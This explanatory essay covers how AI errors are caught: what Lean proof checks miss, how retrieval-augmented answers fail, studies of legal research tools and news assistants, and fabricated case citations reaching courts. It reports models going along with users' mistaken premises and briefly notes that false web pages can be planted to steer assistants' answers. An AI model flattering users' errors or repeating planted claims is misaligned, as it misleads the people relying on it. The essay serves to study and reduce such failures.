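Detecting errors without an answer key has become important because models now produce proofs faster than people can read them. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, and most took about three hours of computing with ChatGPT Pro. Many of the proofs have Lean versions. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the others could contain errors and promised to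 publish corrections. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that more Lean versions will follow.

Some papers in the collection have proofs that Lean has accepted, so a referee doesn't need to search those proofs for faulty inferences. Somebody still has to check the other proofs line by line, and a model's proof can be wrong in places where a human author would be unlikely to make a mistake.

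### What a formal proof leaves unchecked

Lean checks a proof of the statement that somebody typed in, which may not be the statement mathematicians care about. Suppose a model tries to prove that every equation of a certain kind has a solution, but its definition of that kind accidentally excludes all equations. The theorem is then trivially true, and Lean will accept it. Such slips are easy to make. For example, Lean gives 0 for 3 − 5 if both are natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook can change meaning. People still have to read the definitions and the theorem, though that is usually much less work than reading the proof.

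A reader should also check that the proof is complete, since Lean lets an author mark a gap to fill in later or add an unproved assumption. This is easy to do because Lean can list the assumptions behind a theorem.

A Lean check also doesn't show whether a result is new or important. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes that mathematicians have yet to assess the manuscripts. It also quotes Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who advises treating any claim that a single agent solved a problem in one attempt as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the result. A Lean file can't verify such a claim, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who or what wrote it.

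Lean checks the proof but not the citations and explanations around it, which can still contain hallucinations. It would accept a correct proof even if the manuscript's introduction credited the previous best result to a paper that doesn't exist. OpenAI has said that it wants to improve the citations and explanations in future releases.

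## Grounding answers in retrieved sources

Claims about drug doses or court rulings have to be checked against documents that support them, because they can't be verified by running code or writing a proof in Lean. Retrieval fetches such documents before the model answers, so the model can copy a dose from a guideline instead of producing it from its weights.

### From question to citation

A typical system works in five steps. Each of them could spoil the doctor's memo in a different way:

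| Step | What can go wrong | What the doctor would see |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to search | The model relies on its weights | The old 20 mg dose, with no source |
| Write a query | The query is about the wrong issue | A well-cited paragraph that doesn't answer the question |
| Rank the passages | An outdated or irrelevant page comes first | The 20 mg dose, with a link to the old edition |
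| Read the passages | The model misses a condition | A child's dose recommended for an adult |
| Answer and cite | The model cites a source that doesn't support the claim | A blood test every two weeks, with a link to a guideline that gives no interval |

If each step worked 95% of the time and any failure spoiled the answer, only 77% of answers would be sound.

Retrieval software usually ranks passages by their similarity to the query. It converts the query and every passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that texts about similar things get similar numbers. It then picks the closest passages, but a close match can still be irrelevant. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, asked a legal research tool, Lexis+ AI, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It returned an opinion by a different judge in a real case, Luther v.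 Locke, probably because the plaintiff's name was William Luther and the short text used the word "judge" nine times.

Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced the name "retrieval-augmented generation" in 2020. Their system searched Wikipedia once per question and combined the answers suggested by several passages:

p(answer | question) = Σ p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage)

Suppose the ranking gives the old guideline a weight of 0.7 and the new one 0.3, and the model always copies the dose it reads. The model then outputs the outdated dose with probability 0.7, even though it has read both passages correctly.

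Many current assistants let the model control the search. The model reads the first results, writes a better query, opens a page and stops when it judges that it has enough information. This helps with tasks that need several documents, such as finding out who makes a drug and then which trials that company has run. But a wrong conclusion from the first page can misdirect every later search.

### A test of legal research tools

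Legal publishers quickly marketed retrieval as a solution to hallucination. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for Lexis+ AI. In the spring of 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested that tool and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI.

The researchers registered 202 questions publicly before the test, so they couldn't later select the ones the tools got wrong. About 40% were general legal questions, including some from bar exams, and 35% depended on the court or the date. The rest asked for simple facts about a case or contained a false premise. The team graded the answers by hand. Another grader, who saw only the written criteria, agreed with 85% of the grades in a sample of 48.

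An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. It counted as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no sources for its main claims. The last column leaves out incomplete answers:

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
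| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 46% |

GPT-4, which answered without retrieval, hallucinated more often than any of the retrieval-based tools. But it attempted more questions, and when the two Thomson Reuters tools answered, their answers weren't significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to contain an error.

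LexisNexis' claim was true in the narrow sense that the links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could meet this standard by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer.

They compared the hallucinated answers with the documents each tool had retrieved to find likely causes. An answer could have more than one:

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
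|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source didn't apply, for example because another court had overruled it | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model reasoned badly or misread the source | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Westlaw's tool often found useful sources and then misread them, so better search would have helped it less than it would have helped Lexis+ AI. For example, the court's opinion in a case about the online game *Second Life* described the defendant's promise to recognise players' intellectual property. Westlaw's tool reported that promise as the court's own ruling.

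Search can also fail because choosing the right query takes legal knowledge. One question was whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, but the question was about negligence.

These products have changed since the test, and LexisNexis released a second version soon after it, so the figures don't describe what lawyers use now. The questions are still hard. Fan and colleagues took about 200 of HalluHard's 250 legal questions from this study. Even with web search, about a third of the claims that leading models of late 2025 made on the legal part failed verification. The two tests count errors differently, so comparing them doesn't show whether the technology has improved.

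### When the passages don't contain the answer

A wrong answer may occur because the search missed the necessary information or because the model misused what the search found. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separated these causes by checking whether the retrieved text contained enough information to answer the question. For the question "What country does Ali live in?", the passage "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The passage is sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, which suggests that he lives in Paris, France.

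This test doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a system can apply it while running. Gemini 1.5 Pro's judgments matched people's on 93% of 115 difficult examples. On Musique, a set of questions that require combining two to four facts, it labeled the supplied passages insufficient for 55.4% of the questions.

The best models of 2024 usually answered correctly when the passages were sufficient. When they weren't, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Adding passages also made the models abstain less overall:

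| Model | Abstained without passages | Abstained with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Some of this drop is desirable, since a model should answer more questions when it has more information. Gemini's 100% is also so extreme that it may be partly due to the prompt's wording. But in the TruthRL experiments, Llama 3.1 8B also abstained less when it had documents, even before further training. Like a familiar name, a page on roughly the right subject may make a model more likely to answer even when the page doesn't contain the fact it needs.

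The models in Joren and colleagues' tests answered 35–62% of questions correctly even when the retrieved passages were insufficient. Abstaining on all such questions would be the simplest remedy, but it would lose these correct answers. Sometimes the model had already learned the answer in training, sometimes the passages filled one gap in what it had learned, and sometimes it guessed correctly between two options.

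Joren and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier to predict hallucinations from the sufficiency label and the model's stated confidence. The system abstains if the predicted risk is too high. Compared with using confidence alone, this raised the proportion of correct answers by up to 2–10% when both methods answered the same share of questions. It made no difference for Gemma 27B on Musique, where the model got only 18.4% of questions right.

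They also suggest using the sufficiency test to decide whether to search again. That seems better in the doctor's case, since another search might find the current guideline, whereas abstaining leaves the doctor without a dose.

### News answers and their sources

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries had journalists assess how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity handled sources when answering questions about the news in 14 languages. An earlier BBC study had reported many errors, and the broadcasters found that these were not specific to one language or market.

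According to the EBU's summary, reprinted in beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content* and by Library Learning Space, 45% of the assistants' answers had a significant problem. Serious sourcing problems affected 31%, and major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%. At least 11% therefore had a serious sourcing problem but no major accuracy problem. Readers of those answers may learn something true but be unable to confirm it from the source.

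Poor sourcing was also the main reason that 76% of Gemini's answers had significant problems. If the four assistants answered the same number of questions, the other three averaged about 35%, so the overall figure of 45% doesn't describe any of the four well.

In a companion toolkit, the EBU and BBC list several ways sourcing can fail, including invented links and crediting the wrong outlet for a syndicated story. The second error is easy to miss because the link works and the story is real.

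The assistants had improved somewhat since the BBC's study, and those available now may be better still. The EBU (2025) was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Full Fact's daily questions from 2026 suggest that outdated answers are still a problem, but Full Fact used a different method, so its results can't show how much has changed.

### Where little has been written

Retrieval can help a great deal with rare facts, as web search did with Claude Opus 4.5's answers to HalluHard's medical questions. The current guideline for a rare disease may appear too few times in a training corpus for a model to learn its contents, but retrieval requires finding only one copy.

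A fact that is scarce in the training data is often scarce on the web too, since most training text comes from there. Suppose that one page in ten gives a fact wrongly, and that the pages make their mistakes independently. If a model retrieves five pages and follows the majority, it will be wrong about 0.9% of the time. It will be wrong 10% of the time if it finds only one page, or five pages that all copied the same source.

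Models are also worse at judging sources on subjects they know little about. When Lexis+ AI was asked to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact, it relied on a source about "moral turpitude", which is unrelated. A criminal lawyer would notice the mistake, but a person or model that had learned little about either term would not.

A model may retrieve the right source and still not follow it. Magesh and colleagues suggest that if the training data contains far more text about a general rule than about an exception, the model may stick to the general rule even after retrieving a document about the exception. The exception may be the only part of a guideline that matters for a patient with a rare disease.

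False pages are most dangerous when few other sources cover the question. Anyone can publish a page designed to get a claim into assistants' answers. On a well-documented subject, that page is likely to appear alongside many accurate ones, but on a question nobody else has written about, it may be the only result. Checking whether a passage is sufficient to answer the question doesn't help, because a false passage can still be sufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition.

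Full Fact's results fit this account. In its daily test, the chatbots avoided the central falsehoods about sensitive subjects, and there is a lot of reliable material on those subjects. They made major errors in its earlier trial about false claims that were still spreading. A model that searches for a new rumour may find it before anyone has published a correction. Neither trial measured how often assistants repeat false claims from pages they retrieve.

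Language models generate some of the false text that searches return. In November 2026, two High Court judges in England criticised a prosecutor who had cited a case that didn't exist. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that the citation came from an AI response generated during an internet search. A lawyer who avoids chatbots can still pick up a hallucination from a search engine.

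### Invented cases in court

Lawyers can check citations unusually easily, because courts publish their decisions and companies index them, but invented cases still reach judges regularly. The best-known early example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a court in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023. ChatGPT had given them at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the court questioned these, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

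The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a database of such cases. As Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, explains, it covers decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. It had 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were from the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data. Earlier totals come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), Los Angeles Times' *How a custody fight over an old dog* (2026) and the database itself:

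| Date | Cases | Added per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | – |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 27 March 2026 | 1,174 | 4.8 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.5 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The total has more than tripled in ten months, but the pace of additions has been fairly steady in 2026. That pace is only a rough guide to how often people file hallucinated material, because the dates show when cases were counted rather than when the material was filed, and Charlotin relies partly on readers to report cases. Eugene Volokh, a law professor at UCLA, told the Los Angeles Times that thousands of cases may escape notice. There is also no error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people have prepared with AI.

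People representing themselves account for 885 of the American cases. The pattern is stronger in Canada. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports on a separate Canadian database with 284 decisions by 4 November, 230 of which mention nonexistent cases. An analysis of those decisions found that 83% involved people without a lawyer, who often have no subscription to a legal database and nobody to tell them that a citation looks odd.

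But the number of American cases involving lawyers has also risen, from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Courts rarely establish which tool a lawyer used. Where the tool is on record, Vaquill AI counts about 57 cases involving ChatGPT or another GPT model and roughly 30 to 40 involving products sold to lawyers. These cases show that specialist tools haven't ended the problem, but we can't tell which product is safer without knowing how many lawyers use each one.

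Of 3,609 errors analysed by the company LawDistrict, 53% were citations to nonexistent cases, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations, according to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026). Misdescriptions are harder to spot, so their true share is probably higher. One lawyer's filings at the European Court of Human Rights contained all three types, including cases that contradicted her arguments and made-up paragraphs attributed to real judgments. The court barred her from representing clients before it for two years, according to Legal Cheek's *European Court of Human Rights bans lawyer over fake cases* (2026).

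An invented case that nobody catches can become part of the legal record. In a California dispute over custody of a dog named Kyra, one lawyer cited two nonexistent cases. The opposing firm repeated them, including in a draft order that a judge then signed. In Mississippi, a law clerk's use of AI also led a federal court to issue an order containing a nonexistent decision and statements from fictitious people, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). An appeals court moved the case to another judge in October 2026. People searching later could find such invented cases in genuine court documents. Legal databases have had to choose how to represent them, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses.

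### What checking costs

The available remedies differ greatly in price and in what they miss:

| Remedy | Main cost | What it can prevent or catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only a curated collection | Editors' time, and many unanswered questions | Unreliable pages | Misreadings of good sources |
| Look up every citation and search for every quotation | Very little | Invented sources and quotations | Real quotations used misleadingly |
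| Have a model check each claim against its source | Several searches and model calls per claim | Most unsupported claims | Claims on which the model errs |
| Have a person read each source | Minutes per claim | Nearly all errors, if the person does it carefully | Whatever the person skips |

Curated sources evidently aren't enough to prevent hallucination. More than 650 lawyers wrote and edited the material behind Ask Practical Law AI, yet nearly half of its complete answers contained a hallucination. One answer applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws, which the US Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. The same answer cited three articles that discussed the change, including one with "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title. Comparing Ask Practical Law AI with the other tools doesn't isolate the effect of curation, because the products differed in other ways too.

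Looking up citations and quotations catches the most errors for the effort. A program that did both could have flagged up to 73% of the errors before anyone filed them, according to LawDistrict's figures. It would need access to a complete collection of cases, and it would miss genuine quotations used misleadingly, such as the passage in the *Second Life* case that describes what the defendant promised.

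Somebody or something has to read the source to catch the remaining errors. The students who checked HalluHard's judge took about five minutes per claim. At that pace, checking a memo with 50 claims would take just over four hours, which may be longer than writing it without AI.

A model can shorten the work by screening the claims first. Suppose that 10 of the 50 claims are unsupported, and that a model judge misjudges 12% of the supported claims and 12% of the unsupported ones, similar to the error rate of HalluHard's judge on content. It will flag about nine unsupported claims and five supported ones. A person can check those 14 in about 70 minutes, but the judge will probably have missed one unsupported claim.

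Grounding answers in retrieved sources doesn't help if people don't check the answers against them. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer in Louisiana whose clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft written by Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge then found seven quotations that were missing from the cited rulings or misrepresented them.

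Even a good automatic check will probably miss some errors, so it makes sense for a person to check the claims where an error would do the most harm. In the doctor's memo, that means opening the current guideline to confirm the dose, even if the software has found no problem with the dose.
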